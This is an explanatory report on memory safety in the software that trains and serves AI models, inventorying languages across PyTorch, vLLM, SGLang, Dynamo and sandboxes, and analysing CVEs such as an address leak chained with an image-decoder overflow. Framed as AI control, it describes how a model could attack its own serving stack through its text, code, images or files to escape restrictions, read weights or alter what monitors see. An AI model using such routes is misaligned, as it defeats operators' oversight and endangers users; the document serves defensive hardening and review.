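# Memory safety in the software that trains and runs AI models, and what it adds to AI control

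## What memory safety is and why it matters for controlling an AI model

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory it should. A program without memory safety can contain memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space it reserved or using space it has already given back. These errors have long been a main source of security holes. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Software Memory Safety* (2023), Microsoft traced 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 to memory errors, and Google found a similar share in its Chrome browser.

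The programs that train large AI models and serve them to users depend largely on code written in C, C++ and CUDA C++, the variant of C++ for Nvidia's graphics processors. These languages are called memory-unsafe because they do not prevent memory errors by themselves. For most software, the main concern is an outside attacker. A model that writes code and operates tools could also attack the programs that run and contain it, because it supplies them with data. If it tried to get past its restrictions, a memory error in one of those programs could let it do so. People who harden such systems, or assess whether others have done so, need to know to what extent safer languages and machine-checked proofs can prevent this.

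### How a memory error works

A program's memory is, roughly, a long row of numbered cells. Suppose a program reads a list of measurements from a file. The programmer expected 8 measurements, so the program reserves cells 100 to 107. The file begins with a length field, which gives the number of measurements that follow, in this case 12. The program doesn't check whether 12 measurements will fit. It copies them all, filling the reserved cells and then overwriting other data it had stored in cells 108 to 111. The processor allows this because those cells belong to the same program.

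The result depends on what those four cells held. If they were empty, nobody notices. If they held another number, the program continues with a wrong value and may produce a wrong answer much later, in unrelated code. If they held a pointer, which is the address of other data, the program goes to a meaningless address and probably crashes. But programs also keep in memory the addresses of the instructions they will run next. If the ninth number overwrites one of these, whoever made the file can choose that number to make the program continue at an address they want. The attacker then has whatever the program had, including its files, network connections and permissions. So a bug report that mentions only a crash may describe an error that could also let an attacker take over the program.

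Reading too far is harder to notice. The program returns the data it was meant to read along with the contents of neighbouring memory cells, which may include a password or another user's text.

The errors described so far are all out-of-bounds accesses. The other main kind of memory error concerns time. Programs request memory when they need it and release it when they are done, and the same cells are then reused. If one part of the program has kept the old address, it can later read or write cells that now hold something unrelated. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?*, describe this error, use after release (usually called "use-after-free"), along with two related ones, releasing the same memory twice and reading memory before the program has put anything in it, which can expose old contents. A length check does not prevent use after release, since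 the access may fall entirely within the bounds of the old region. A language designed to exclude memory errors must therefore prevent both out-of-bounds access and these errors of timing.

Developers who stay with C or C++ have other defences. Operating systems can shuffle the layout of memory and block data from being run as code. The NSA judges that these measures make an attack much harder but not impossible. Tools that examine source code find only some memory errors, even in the simplest programs, and raise many false alarms. Attackers and defenders both use fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. A flaw reported in public software usually gets a CVE, an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, most often with a severity score from 0 to 10, called a CVSS score. Formal verification goes further than searching for errors,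 because it gives a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification in every case the proof covers.

### How Python, Go and Rust prevent it

A memory-safe language is one whose ordinary code cannot cause memory errors. In Python, Go or Rust, an attempt to write to the ninth place of a list with eight places produces an error before any memory outside the list changes. The error may stop the program, so a bad file can still take a service down, but the neighbouring data stays intact and the attacker gains no control.

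In Python and Go, the programmer doesn't decide when to release memory. The language's runtime software reclaims it once nothing in the program refers to it. *Off to the Races* (Cox, 2010) says that Go has "no way to release memory", so no old address is left pointing to memory that now holds other data. Automatic reclamation and checks on every list access both slow programs down, which is one reason developers of fast numerical software have stayed with C++.

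Rust achieves the same without a garbage collector. Exactly one variable owns each value, and the compiler inserts code to free the value when that variable goes out of scope. Until then, other parts of the program may borrow the value, either any number of them to read it or just one to write to it, and no borrow may outlast the value. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs and rejects code that breaks them. Most bounds checks have to happen while the program is running, because the compiler can't determine in advance what a file's length field will contain.

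The rules also reject some programs that are memory-safe. For those programs, and for work close to the hardware, Rust has the unsafe block, a marked section of code in which the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* chapter lists five operations that only unsafe code may perform. The two that matter most here are calling a function marked unsafe and following a raw pointer, which is an address the compiler has not confirmed is valid. The other three involve mutable global variables, certain declarations about types, and a C-style data structure whose contents the compiler cannot identify. The compiler still runs its other checks inside the block. Calls from Rust into C are unsafe by default because C does not enforce Rust's rules and the Rust compiler cannot check the C code.

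The same chapter gives the example of a function that splits a list in two at a given position, so that two parts of a program can write to the two halves. The compiler rejects the obvious version because it counts this as two writers on one list, although the halves do not overlap. The working version first checks that the position is not beyond the end of the list, then makes the split in an unsafe block. Other programmers can call the function from ordinary Rust without writing any unsafe code. But the check is outside the block. If someone deleted it, the function could give callers access to memory past the end of the list, even though no line marked unsafe had changed. A reviewer can start with the marked lines, but also has to read the code that each unsafe block relies on.

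There is decent evidence that Rust's "unsafe" marks are in the right place. Xu and colleagues manually reviewed 186 memory bugs in Rust software, including every Rust CVE of this kind up to the end of 2020. All but one, a compiler bug, required unsafe code. Many were mild because the library did not cause a memory error on its own, but only offered a function that let a caller cause one without writing unsafe code. Since the study covers only reported bugs, it can show where Rust's memory errors arise but not how many are left.

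Jung (2025) argues in *There is no memory safety without thread safety* that Go is not strictly memory-safe, although the NSA lists it as such alongside Python, Java, Swift, Rust and several others. Some values in Go occupy more than one memory cell, and if one thread reads such a value while another is replacing it, the first thread can get half of the old value and half of the new. Jung's short demonstration uses no unsafe features, yet it crashes because it treats the number 42 as a memory address. Java and ordinary Rust rule out this outcome by design. According to Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions*, a race of this sort in Rust can break memory safety only in combination with unsafe code.

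Despite this exception, Jung places Go much closer to a typical safe language than to C, and thinks it plausible that attackers gain less from such races than from a plain out-of-bounds write. Cox had described the problem fifteen years earlier and thought it important only for services that run code from untrusted programmers. He knew of no such services at the time. An AI agent that writes its own programs fits the description of an untrusted programmer fairly well, so relying on the Go language alone to contain its code would be a mistake. The memory-safe label seems fair for a Go program that only handles data from a model, as long as readers keep the exception in mind.

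Python's safety has a larger gap, and it matters more for AI. Python programs constantly call native code, which is compiled code that runs directly on the processor, much of it written in C or C++. Python's protections don't extend to that code. AI software is an extreme case, because native code does nearly all the heavy arithmetic beneath a layer of Python. To judge whether a Python program is memory-safe, one therefore has to know what code it calls.

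### The path of a request

When a user asks an AI agent to fix a bug, the request passes through a chain of programs. The public documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, describes most of that chain. An inference engine loads a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), runs the model, and turns its output tokens (numbered fragments of text) into a response.

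In the design that vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes, the request first reaches a web server process. This process also runs the tokenizer, which converts the text into tokens, and loads any images or other media in the request. Media files contain their own dimensions, so even at this early step, the process is reading length fields that a stranger filled in.

The web server passes the tokens to a second process, the engine core, which decides which requests run next and allots memory to them. The engine saves intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it does not have to compute them again. According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, it stores them in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. The engine uses tables of block numbers to find each request's data on the graphics processor. This is the same kind of bookkeeping as with cells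 100 to 107, but for hundreds of thousands of blocks shared among many users, and a wrong entry could mix one user's data with another's.

Each graphics processor has its own worker process. The worker loads its share of the weights and launches GPU kernels, small programs that do the model's calculations on the graphics processor. (These are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) The calculations give a score for every token in the vocabulary, the engine picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the response is complete. A server with four graphics processors typically runs six processes: one web server, one engine core and four workers.

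The engine then turns the tokens back into text, and an output parser searches the text for tool calls, the model's requests to run a command or open a file. In the "auto" mode described in vLLM's *Tool Calling* guide, the model's output is unconstrained and the parser extracts whatever calls it can find, which may be malformed. Operators can instead have the engine block every token that would break a prescribed format, so that the parser receives only well-formed calls. This requires another component, which Gordic notes is third-party code, to compile the format's grammar and track it token by token. The parser can also run outside the engine. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing* guide for Dynamo, its system for serving models, lets operators choose between Dynamo's own parser and the one in the engine's front end, so a reviewer has to find out which one runs.

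The application that sent the request, not the engine, carries out the tool calls. For a coding agent, a call is often a command or a whole program, and a careful operator runs it in a sandbox, which limits what the code inside can reach. Many sandboxes are virtual machines, which depend on a virtual machine monitor, the program on the host computer that runs them and emulates their devices. The application sends the command's output back to the model as part of the next request, and the agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one task.

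### When the possible attacker is the model

AI control refers to measures meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts it with AI alignment, which aims to ensure that the system does not try. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023. Much of their work is on monitoring, such as having an older, better-understood model check what a newer one does and call in a human when something looks suspicious.

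Such schemes work only if the monitor sees what the agent did and its verdict takes effect. Both depend on ordinary software. An agent that gained control of the program that records its actions, or the one that enforces its limits, would no longer have to fool the monitor. CSET therefore lists robust infrastructure as a control measure, and mentions that some programming languages can exclude whole classes of vulnerabilities. It also warns that current control methods might fail against agents with very advanced cybersecurity skills.

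In ordinary security work, the attacker is outside the system and the web server is what they reach first. Programs further in mostly handle data that the operator's own software produced, so their developers have had some excuse for checking it less strictly. In AI control, as CSET puts it, the immediate source of threats is the AI agent itself, and the agent's data enters the system behind the web server. That data comes in three kinds, which give an attacker quite different amounts of freedom.

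The first is the model's output text. Every program that converts, parses, logs or displays it is processing data the model chose. Near the engine, the model's choices are limited, because it can produce only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a program can easily check that a token's number is in range. The model has more freedom at the output parser, which must handle arbitrary text, and more still in any application that passes a tool call's arguments to other software.

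A model can do far more when it runs code in a sandbox. Its program can make any request the sandbox permits, with any values and any number of times, and can adjust after each result. The exposed software is then the sandbox itself and whatever lies directly beneath it, such as the operating system or the virtual machine monitor.

Files are the third kind, and probably the easiest to overlook. An agent that works on AI research writes datasets, configuration files and model checkpoints (saved sets of weights), and other programs load them later, perhaps on another machine with wider access and no sandbox. In *AI Security at Scale*, a 2026 conference talk, Keys describes how native code uses the sizes and offsets in a model file as memory reservations, loop limits and addresses. The file can load without an error even if nobody has checked that its fields, each valid alone, are consistent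 with one another. In the small example above, 8 was a reasonable amount of space and 12 was a reasonable length, and the error came from combining them. Keys is concerned with files from model hubs and outside vendors, but the same reasoning applies to files from an agent, since the loader handles a file the same way whoever wrote it.

An attacker who took control of a worker process could read the model's weights without a second break-in, because the weights are held in the memory of the worker processes or of the graphics processors they manage. Copying the weights elsewhere would still require a way out of the data centre. Because the weights of leading models are so large, CSET suggests limiting the total volume of data that can leave. The engine also handles other users' conversations and produces the text that a monitor reads, so an attacker who controlled it could read those conversations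 and alter that text.

Memory safety is only one part of AI control. A model could still misuse a permission it was given or exploit a mistake in a program's logic, even if the program is perfectly memory-safe. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls memory-safe languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for this class of vulnerability, and the claim covers only that class. Memory-safe languages do have an advantage over shuffling the memory layout that seems especially relevant to AI control. Shuffling lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, so its value depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. A memory-safe language prevents certain errors from occurring, so even a very skilled model can't find them.

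Someone reviewing such a system needs to work out, in order, what is unsafe, what the model can reach, what can be replaced and what risks remain. The first step is to list the components written in C, C++ and CUDA, the native code beneath each Python package, and the unsafe blocks in any Rust code. The reviewer then has to follow the model's text, code and files to every program that processes them, including those that open a file weeks later. A memory-unsafe parser that reads everything the model writes is a much greater concern than a memory-unsafe program that never touches the model's data. The benefit of replacing a component depends on the language of the old code as much as on that of the new. For example, vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)* page describes the option of replacing a Python web server with a Rust one, which removes memory errors only to the extent that the Python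 version was calling native code. Even after a thorough replacement, the remaining sources of risk will probably include the unsafe blocks, the compiler, the graphics driver, the hardware and all mistakes unrelated to memory.

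## Taking stock of which parts are written in which languages

The best place to start an inventory is a machine already running the service, because the operating system can list the compiled libraries each process has loaded, while a project's documentation describes everything the program can use. The reviewer matches each library to a source repository and version, counts the code there by language, and notes which libraries come without source code. Package names alone are not enough, because many Python packages contain compiled libraries, sometimes including copies of other projects' code.

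There are two common ways to measure how much of the code is in each language. The free program cloc counts lines of code, skipping blank lines and comments. GitHub, which hosts most of this software, shows a bar for each repository with each language's share of the code, based on file sizes in bytes. The bar takes no effort to read, but it covers only one repository and usually includes the tests.

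### PyTorch as an example

PyTorch is a library for building and training neural networks, and many inference engines run on top of it. *PyTorch overview*, a page that the software company Factory generated automatically from the repository, lists about 570,000 lines of Python, 800,000 of C++, 390,000 of C++ headers (files of shared declarations that often also contain working code) and 110,000 of CUDA. About 70 percent of the code, or 1.3 million of 1.87 million lines, is in memory-unsafe languages. The figures are rounded and exclude third-party code. The overview doesn't give the PyTorch version or the counting method, so nobody can repeat the count exactly.

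OpenNN's *Source lines of code* gives a better count of 834,319 lines of C and C++ in PyTorch, or 920,576 with CUDA and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. OpenNN is a small rival library that advertises its own compactness, so its developers have a reason to make PyTorch look big. But they name the tool (cloc), the version (2.12.0) and the directories, so anyone can check the result.

Half of the C and C++, about 419,000 lines, is in the tensor library, which does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Another 352,000 lines connect Python to the C++ code and run the gradient computation used in training. About 50,000 lines define basic types, including the storage for the arrays, and the remaining 13,000 are left over from an older framework.

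The two counts differ by about 380,000 lines, which is close to Factory's figure for headers. OpenNN may have left headers out, though tests and blank lines could also explain much of the gap. OpenNN did not count PyTorch's Python, so its figures don't give a new percentage. Combining its 921,000 lines with Factory's 570,000 lines of Python would give 62 percent, but that mixes two counting methods, so "60 to 70 percent" is about as precise an estimate as these counts support.

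The number of lines of native code is more useful than the percentage. A reviewer has to deal with roughly 900,000 lines of PyTorch's own native code, however much Python somebody adds. The percentage can also mislead. In 2024 RepositoryStats, a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed the primary language of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, as C++. By August 2026 Good First Issue's *NVIDIA/TensorRT-LLM* listed it as Python. The label can change simply because the Python part grew faster, so the change doesn't mean that Nvidia replaced its C++. The project's README, NVIDIA's *TensorRT LLM*, describes both Python and C++ runtimes, as well as custom GPU kernels.

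### The inventory by layer

An engine's own repository can look much safer than PyTorch's. In a copy of vLLM's repository from before it contained any Rust, GitHub's language bar shows 88.0 percent Python, 6.4 percent CUDA, 3.9 percent C++ and 0.3 percent C, so 10.6 percent is in memory-unsafe languages. For SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, a copy from about January 2026 shows 79.2 percent Python, 9.9 percent Rust, and 9.4 percent CUDA and C++ together.

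But both engines run on PyTorch, so their worker processes load PyTorch's native code along with their own. All the code in a worker shares the same memory, so an error in any part can corrupt the rest. The 88 percent figure is therefore a poor description of what runs in a vLLM worker, though it fairly describes what vLLM's developers wrote.

llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, is the opposite case. Its README, llama.cpp's *LLM inference in C/C++*, describes a plain C and C++ program without dependencies, plus custom CUDA kernels. Nearly the whole engine is memory-unsafe, but the inventory is short, because apart from the graphics libraries most of what runs is in one repository. ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists its main language as C++ in January 2026.

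The table extends this to the other layers. Rows with no figure in the last column give only the language of the main code, so a reviewer should count the code in the installed version.

| Layer | Component | Main languages | Share, count or remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | PyTorch | Python, C++, CUDA | 921,000 lines of C, C++, CUDA and HIP in version 2.12.0 |
| | JAX | Python, C++ | Depends on XLA, a separate compiler in C++ |
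| Inference engines | vLLM | Python, CUDA, C++ | 88.0% Python, 10.6% memory-unsafe, before the Rust front end |
| | SGLang | Python, Rust, CUDA, C++ | 79.2% Python, 9.9% Rust, 9.4% memory-unsafe, about January 2026 |
| | TensorRT-LLM | Python, C++, CUDA | Main language C++ in 2024, Python in August 2026 |
| | llama.cpp | C++, C, CUDA | Main language C++, January 2026 |
| Serving systems | NVIDIA Dynamo | Rust, Go, Python | 55.5% Rust, 28.5% Go, 9.3% Python, 2.1% C++ in an early copy |
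| | NVIDIA Triton Inference Server | C++ | Also runs models through Python back ends |
| Tokenizers | Hugging Face tokenizers | Rust | Python programs call it as native code |
| | tiktoken | Rust, Python | OpenAI's tokenizer |
| | SentencePiece | C++ | Google's tokenizer |
| Weight formats | safetensors | Rust | Other readers of the format exist |
| | GGUF | C, C++ | llama.cpp's format |
| | pickle | C, Python | A file can make Python run code by design |
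| Communication libraries | NCCL | C++, CUDA | Moves data between Nvidia processors |
| | Gloo | C++ | One of PyTorch's companion libraries |
| | NIXL | C++ | Moves data for Dynamo and vLLM |
| GPU libraries and drivers | cuDNN | C++, CUDA | Mostly closed |
| | Nvidia's Linux driver | C | Kernel modules open, much of the rest closed |
| Media decoders | FFmpeg | C, assembly | Many Python media packages wrap it |
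| Sandboxes | runc | Go, some C | Starts containers |
| | gVisor | Go | Handles a program's system calls itself |
| | Firecracker | Rust | Virtual machine monitor |
| | QEMU | C | Virtual machine monitor and emulator |

NVIDIA Triton Inference Server is unrelated to Triton, a language that PyTorch and vLLM use for writing GPU kernels. A weight format has no programming language of its own, so the safety of opening a safetensors file depends on the program that opens it, which may be the Rust library or another reader written in C++.

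The table also shows that the sandbox layer and the tokenizers have good options in Go and Rust. The frameworks, communication libraries, drivers and media decoders have almost no options that are memory-safe throughout.

PyTorch has long used pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, for checkpoints. A pickle file can specify functions for Python to call while loading it, so a malicious file can do harm without exploiting a memory error. Rewriting the loader in Rust while keeping that feature would not make it safe.

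### What the numbers leave out

Dependencies are usually the largest part that these counts leave out. PyTorch's README lists Intel MKL, cuDNN and NCCL as libraries that PyTorch relies on for speed, but neither count of PyTorch includes them. A listing by githublb shows several companion libraries in separate repositories: Gloo for communication and FBGEMM for matrix arithmetic, both in C++, and cpuinfo in C. The vLLM project also keeps some GPU kernels outside its main repository, which is the one GitHub's language bar describes. Its list of repositories in late 2025 included FlashMLA in C++ and DeepGEMM in CUDA.

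Dependencies also change between versions. For example, according to its release notes, vLLM 0.29.0 no longer includes the PyAV video decoder, a Python wrapper around FFmpeg. This removes one way for vLLM to reach FFmpeg's large body of C code. But FFmpeg may still be on the machine, because other video packages, such as OpenCV, often include a copy. Only the list of loaded libraries can show whether FFmpeg is still being loaded.

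Reviewers now also have to track engine and framework versions separately. In November 2026, vLLM (2026) described moving its compiled code to a stable PyTorch interface so that operators can install a compatible new PyTorch without rebuilding vLLM. This should make security fixes quicker to install, but reviewers can tell less from vLLM's version number about which PyTorch code is running.

Closed libraries such as MKL and cuDNN are harder to inventory because their vendors ship them as compiled files, so outsiders can't count lines or look for missing checks. An accurate inventory would list each one with its name, version and vendor, and the word "unknown". Leaving them out would make a stack look safer the more closed code it contained.

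Generated code is also easy to miss, because it may not exist until somebody builds or runs the program. According to Factory, PyTorch's build uses a package called torchgen to produce C++ code for tensor operations, gradients and Python bindings from two description files. A count of the code in the repository includes the description files but not the resulting C++. While a program runs, PyTorch's torch.compile feature records what a Python model does, then generates new GPU kernels or C++ code for it. A production server may therefore be running native code that isn't in any repository.

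AI agents write some of the native code too. In October 2026 vLLM published an account of using agents to speed up the GPU code for the model Kimi K3, with tests to check that the results stayed correct. According to another post, agents cut the time per token for Reflection's Beam model by a factor of 2.71. A line count includes this code but doesn't show that its author may be a model much like the one the code will run, which someone working on AI control would want to know. An inventory could record who or what wrote each kernel, and who reviewed it.

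Some memory accesses can't be classified by programming language. Large services often have one machine process the prompt and another generate the response, so the saved intermediate results must move between them. In October 2026, the vLLM project described a method in which the first machine writes these results directly into the second machine's memory over the network. Software supplies the address, and the network hardware performs the write. Rust's compiler can check the program that computes the address but not the write itself.

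Even a perfect count would measure only how much code there is, and how exposed the code is to attackers matters more. Most of PyTorch's tensor library does arithmetic on arrays whose shapes the engine has already worked out. An attacker who controls only the prompt can influence little there beyond the arrays' lengths and the numbers in them. XGrammar, a C++ library that makes a model's output follow a prescribed format, is tiny by comparison, but the format may come straight from a request, and an agent that can send its own requests could write that format itself. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026) lists a new option that generates XGrammar constraints for tool calls automatically. XGrammar would probably be the better choice for a team with time to examine only one of the two libraries.

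The same goes for the code that opens files. A checkpoint loader might be a few thousand of PyTorch's 900,000 lines, but it reads sizes and offsets chosen by the file's author. Published vulnerabilities are one way to find such code. Before looking at them, a reviewer can sort the inventory into code that interprets outside data and code that only calculates with data already checked elsewhere. The second group is large, but reviewing it can usually wait as long as the checks exist.

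### The move to Rust in serving

Since about 2025, developers have been moving the part of the serving stack that handles text into Rust. Their main reason is speed.

Dynamo, for example, sits above the engines and distributes requests among them. GitHub's language bar for an early copy of Dynamo shows more Rust than all other languages combined, and according to its README, Dynamo is "Built in Rust for performance, Python for extensibility". In version 1.3.0, released in July 2026, the front end, parsers and router are in Rust, and Dynamo uses Hugging Face's tokenizers library directly. The same release installs vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM as the engine underneath, including its C++ and CUDA code. NVIDIA's own transfer library, NIXL, is in C++, according to the project list in NVIDIA's *ai dynamo*.

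SGLang has a gateway that does similar work. Its README describes tokenization, the parsing of reasoning text and the parsing of tool calls as fully Rust, "for maximum throughput". But according to the gateway's build instructions, the recommended production build of its Python package includes OpenSSL, an encryption library written in C. Encryption code handles unchecked data from the network, so a reviewer who reads "fully Rust" still has to list the Rust program's own dependencies, just as for a Python program.

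The fullest explanation of the move comes from Shepherd Model Gateway (SMG), a project by Simo Lin and Chang Su of the LightSeek Foundation. According to PyTorch's *SMG*, the developers set out to improve how requests were distributed among copies of a model, and found that converting text to tokens and back had become a bottleneck in both vLLM and SGLang. The engines already used tokenizers in Rust or C++ but called them through Python, whose standard interpreter has a lock that lets only one thread run Python code at a time. On a large cluster, expensive graphics processors therefore sat idle waiting for text processing.

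SMG takes all the work that doesn't need a graphics processor out of the engine. The gateway converts text to tokens, prepares images, sends the tokens to the engine, and parses the reasoning and tool calls as new tokens arrive. The engine only receives and returns tokens. Its developers say Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba Cloud and Together AI use SMG in production.

Tests of the design covered eight models and two engines, with 1,082 matched comparisons. With 256 simultaneous requests, throughput was about 8 percent higher. In the best case, a fast 70-billion-parameter model with long prompts, it was 3.5 times as high. These tests compared two protocols for communicating with the engine, a compact binary one and ordinary web requests. They did not compare Rust with Python, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the language.

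vLLM's Rust front end does part of the same work. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, from a company that works on vLLM, describes it as an early-stage replacement for the layer that receives requests, converts text and parses tool calls, while the engine core stays in Python. The developers merged an experimental version into vLLM 0.22.0, and in vLLM 0.23.0 the source code became part of the main repository. By vLLM 0.26.0 it accepted video and audio. Operators have to switch it on, so a recent version of vLLM does not by itself mean that the Rust code is running.

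Since all this replaces mostly Python, the gain in memory safety depends on which native code it also replaces. Moving from a C++ tokenizer in the engine to a Rust one in the gateway makes a parser of untrusted text memory-safe, but there is little gain if the old tokenizer was already in Rust.

Handling images and video in Rust could bring a larger gain. SMG's developers rewrote major parts of Hugging Face's image processing in Rust. They list preprocessing, tensor operations and model-specific transformations, but not the decoding of compressed image files, which is the riskier step. vLLM's Rust front end supports video, but the decoding may happen outside Rust, since Rust programs often decode video by calling FFmpeg, which is written mainly in C.

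The gateways also change what an attacker could gain. Besides parsing tool calls, SMG can carry them out through connections to outside tools, for which it holds the credentials, and it runs the workflows in which someone approves a call. It also stores the chat history, and operators can add plug-ins for compliance logging. A program that reads everything the model writes therefore also contains several of the controls on the model. That is a strong reason to write it in a memory-safe language, but it also makes ordinary logic errors in the gateway more serious, and Rust doesn't prevent those.

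None of these projects gives memory safety as its main reason for moving to Rust. Rust's compiler applies the same checks whatever the developers' motive, but a team that chose Rust for speed may use unsafe blocks or a C library when those are faster, and has not committed to limiting them. A reviewer should therefore count the unsafe blocks and C dependencies before crediting a project with memory safety.

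The move to memory-safe languages has not reached the GPU code. rvLLM, an independent project to rewrite vLLM in Rust, has 23 Rust packages but still uses 15 CUDA kernels. PegaFlow, a service for storing and sharing intermediate results, has a Rust program at its core, but vLLM's summary also mentions direct sharing of GPU memory and direct memory transfer over the network, which programs generally access through C libraries. Languages that could make GPU kernels safer are at a much earlier stage.

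### What the leading labs have disclosed

All of this software is public, but the strongest models run on mostly private stacks, and the labs have disclosed only parts of them. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, and it publishes tiktoken. Google has said that it trained its Gemini models with JAX. In a September 2025 account of three service faults, Anthropic wrote that it runs Claude on Nvidia processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. That implies at least three sets of drivers and compilers, each with its own native code.

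SGLang's README lists xAI among the organisations that use it, and says it runs on more than 400,000 graphics processors worldwide. The README doesn't specify what xAI uses SGLang for, which version it runs or what it has changed. A lab could use an open-source engine for research and a private one to serve customers.

The software that open-weight developers use is somewhat easier to identify. Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection have worked with the vLLM team so that their models would run on vLLM from the day of release. This shows what their users can run, but it is weaker evidence of what the developers use for their own services.

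In a 2026 post on its benchmark results, the vLLM team acknowledges that the fastest inference systems have historically been proprietary, built inside model labs, large cloud companies and chip makers. The team argues that open software has caught up. Even if that is right, a lab with a working private engine has little reason to announce a switch to open software or, if it keeps its engine, to publish which languages that engine is written in.

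No leading lab appears to have published an inventory of its stack by language. The public components are still a reasonable guide to what a private stack probably contains, because everyone who uses Nvidia's processors needs Nvidia's driver, and writing a framework to replace PyTorch or JAX would be a huge job. But no outsider has examined the code that is unique to a lab. That code may include the scheduler, the output parser and the programs that record what an agent did, which are among the parts that matter most for AI control. An assessor would need the lab's list of components and versions for a running server, and permission to check it against the machine.

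## Reading the record of vulnerabilities in inference engines and model loaders

Published vulnerabilities show where code that handles outside data has already failed, so they help a reviewer decide which parts of an inventory to examine first. But people write register entries mainly to tell operators whether they need to update. Someone working on AI control needs to learn more from an entry, mainly who supplies the data that reaches the flaw, whether a memory-safe language would have prevented the flaw, and whether the fix removed its cause.

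Entries usually describe the attacker as "remote" and often as "unauthenticated", meaning anyone who can connect to the program without logging in. The reviewer has to work out whether the model can do the same. A model whose sandbox has no route to the engine can't use a flaw that is reachable only through the engine's network interface, but an agent that starts other agents by sending requests to the same engine might be able to. Images are a less obvious route. When an agent takes a screenshot or draws a chart, the application may send the picture back to the model in the next request, and the engine then decodes a file that the agent made.

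Whether a memory-safe language would have helped depends on the type of error. Most entries have a code from a public list of software weaknesses called CWE, but the codes aren't a reliable way to find memory errors. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute about a flaw in llama.cpp, has the code for a race condition, although its text describes memory being used after it was released. Anyone who counted memory errors by code would miss it. Even when a memory-safe language would have helped, the error could still cause a crash that takes the service down.

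"Patched in version X" can mean that the developers corrected the faulty code, restricted who can reach it, or switched the feature off by default. Switching it off doesn't protect an operator who needs the feature and turns it back on.

### Prompt embeddings and media files in vLLM

Users of vLLM can send a prompt as embeddings, the lists of numbers that the engine would otherwise compute from the prompt's tokens. According to *CVE-2025-62164* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, versions of vLLM from 0.10.2 up to 0.11.1 loaded these numbers without sufficient checks. PyTorch has an integrity check for the kind of array involved, but PyTorch 2.8.0 turned it off by default. This allowed an out-of-bounds write, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it.

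Anyone with access to vLLM's completions interface could supply such data. A model would need that access too, because its own text doesn't arrive as embeddings. vLLM's part of the code is in Python, so a reviewer who looked only at vLLM's repository might have called the code memory-safe, but the faulty write happened in PyTorch's native code. Ordinary Rust would have turned that write into an error, and a changed default in another library can't switch off Rust's bounds checks.

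The entry dates from November 20, 2025 and lists 0.11.1 as the patched version. A second entry, CVE-2026-56340, corrected this seven months later. According to NVD, the first fix had only disabled prompt embeddings by default and left the root cause in place. Operators who turned them back on still lacked the check for multimodal embeddings, which represent images and other media, until vLLM 0.13.0. That version was released by early February 2026 at the latest, so the repair was available for at least four months before the register had an entry for the remaining flaw. A reviewer who checked version numbers against the register in April would have counted 0.11.1 as safe from it.

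NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, scored the second flaw only as a loss of service, although its description also includes possible memory corruption. Anyone using the scores to separate takeovers from outages would classify it as an outage.

The other vLLM case, CVE-2026-22778, combines errors in two programs. vLLM's Python layer could disclose a memory address to a client, in versions that NVD lists as 0.8.3 up to 0.14.1. A decoder for JPEG 2000 images, which vLLM reaches through the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg, could write past the end of its memory. Together, the two errors could let an attacker run code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives the combination a score of 9.8, with no login needed, and traces the overflow to CVE-2025-9951, an entry for the decoder from the year before. A reviewer who had listed vLLM but not the libraries it depends on would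 have had no reason to look up that earlier entry.

The leaked address undoes most of the protection that comes from randomizing the memory layout. According to NVD, it reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs from 4 billion to about 8. Python's memory safety didn't prevent the leak, because sending a number to a client isn't a memory error. Replacing the decoder with one written in a memory-safe language would have broken the chain, because the leaked address is of little use to an attacker who can't corrupt memory. Rewriting the Python layer in Rust could have left both errors in place.

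This is the most relevant of the vLLM memory errors for an agent without direct access to the engine's interface, because the agent can send pictures back to itself. It is also hard to confirm that the flaw has been fixed. NVD's entry lists 0.14.1 as the fixed version without separating the two errors, so a reviewer should also check the decoder's version. Red Hat found no workaround that met its criteria, so updating was the only remedy, and updates can take a while to reach people who use vLLM as part of another product. Red Hat was still adding update notices for its own products to the entry on June 29, 2026, almost five months after it appeared.

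### An old error in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server

NVIDIA Triton Inference Server is written mainly in C++. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes how an engineer at the security firm found two memory errors in it, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, during their first month in the job. The server reserved temporary memory based on the incoming web request, with no limit on the amount. At least one of the errors had been in the code for more than five years.

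The engineer began by scanning Triton's source code with Semgrep, a tool that looks for risky patterns, using a set of public rules. Semgrep flagged the same pattern in several places. The engineer at first thought the problem was theoretical and had little practical effect, and only further manual work showed that a request could crash the server. The NSA is probably right that such tools raise many false alarms, but a warning dismissed as theoretical may simply not have been investigated for long enough. Triton was also a target in that year's Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, so it was not an obscure piece of software.

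Both flaws have a score of 9.8, which reflects the possibility of running code on the server, although only a crash has been demonstrated. The engineer built a small testing system to look for a way to run code and did not find one. Trail of Bits still considers code execution realistic, because the security company Wiz had disclosed another Triton vulnerability that allowed it.

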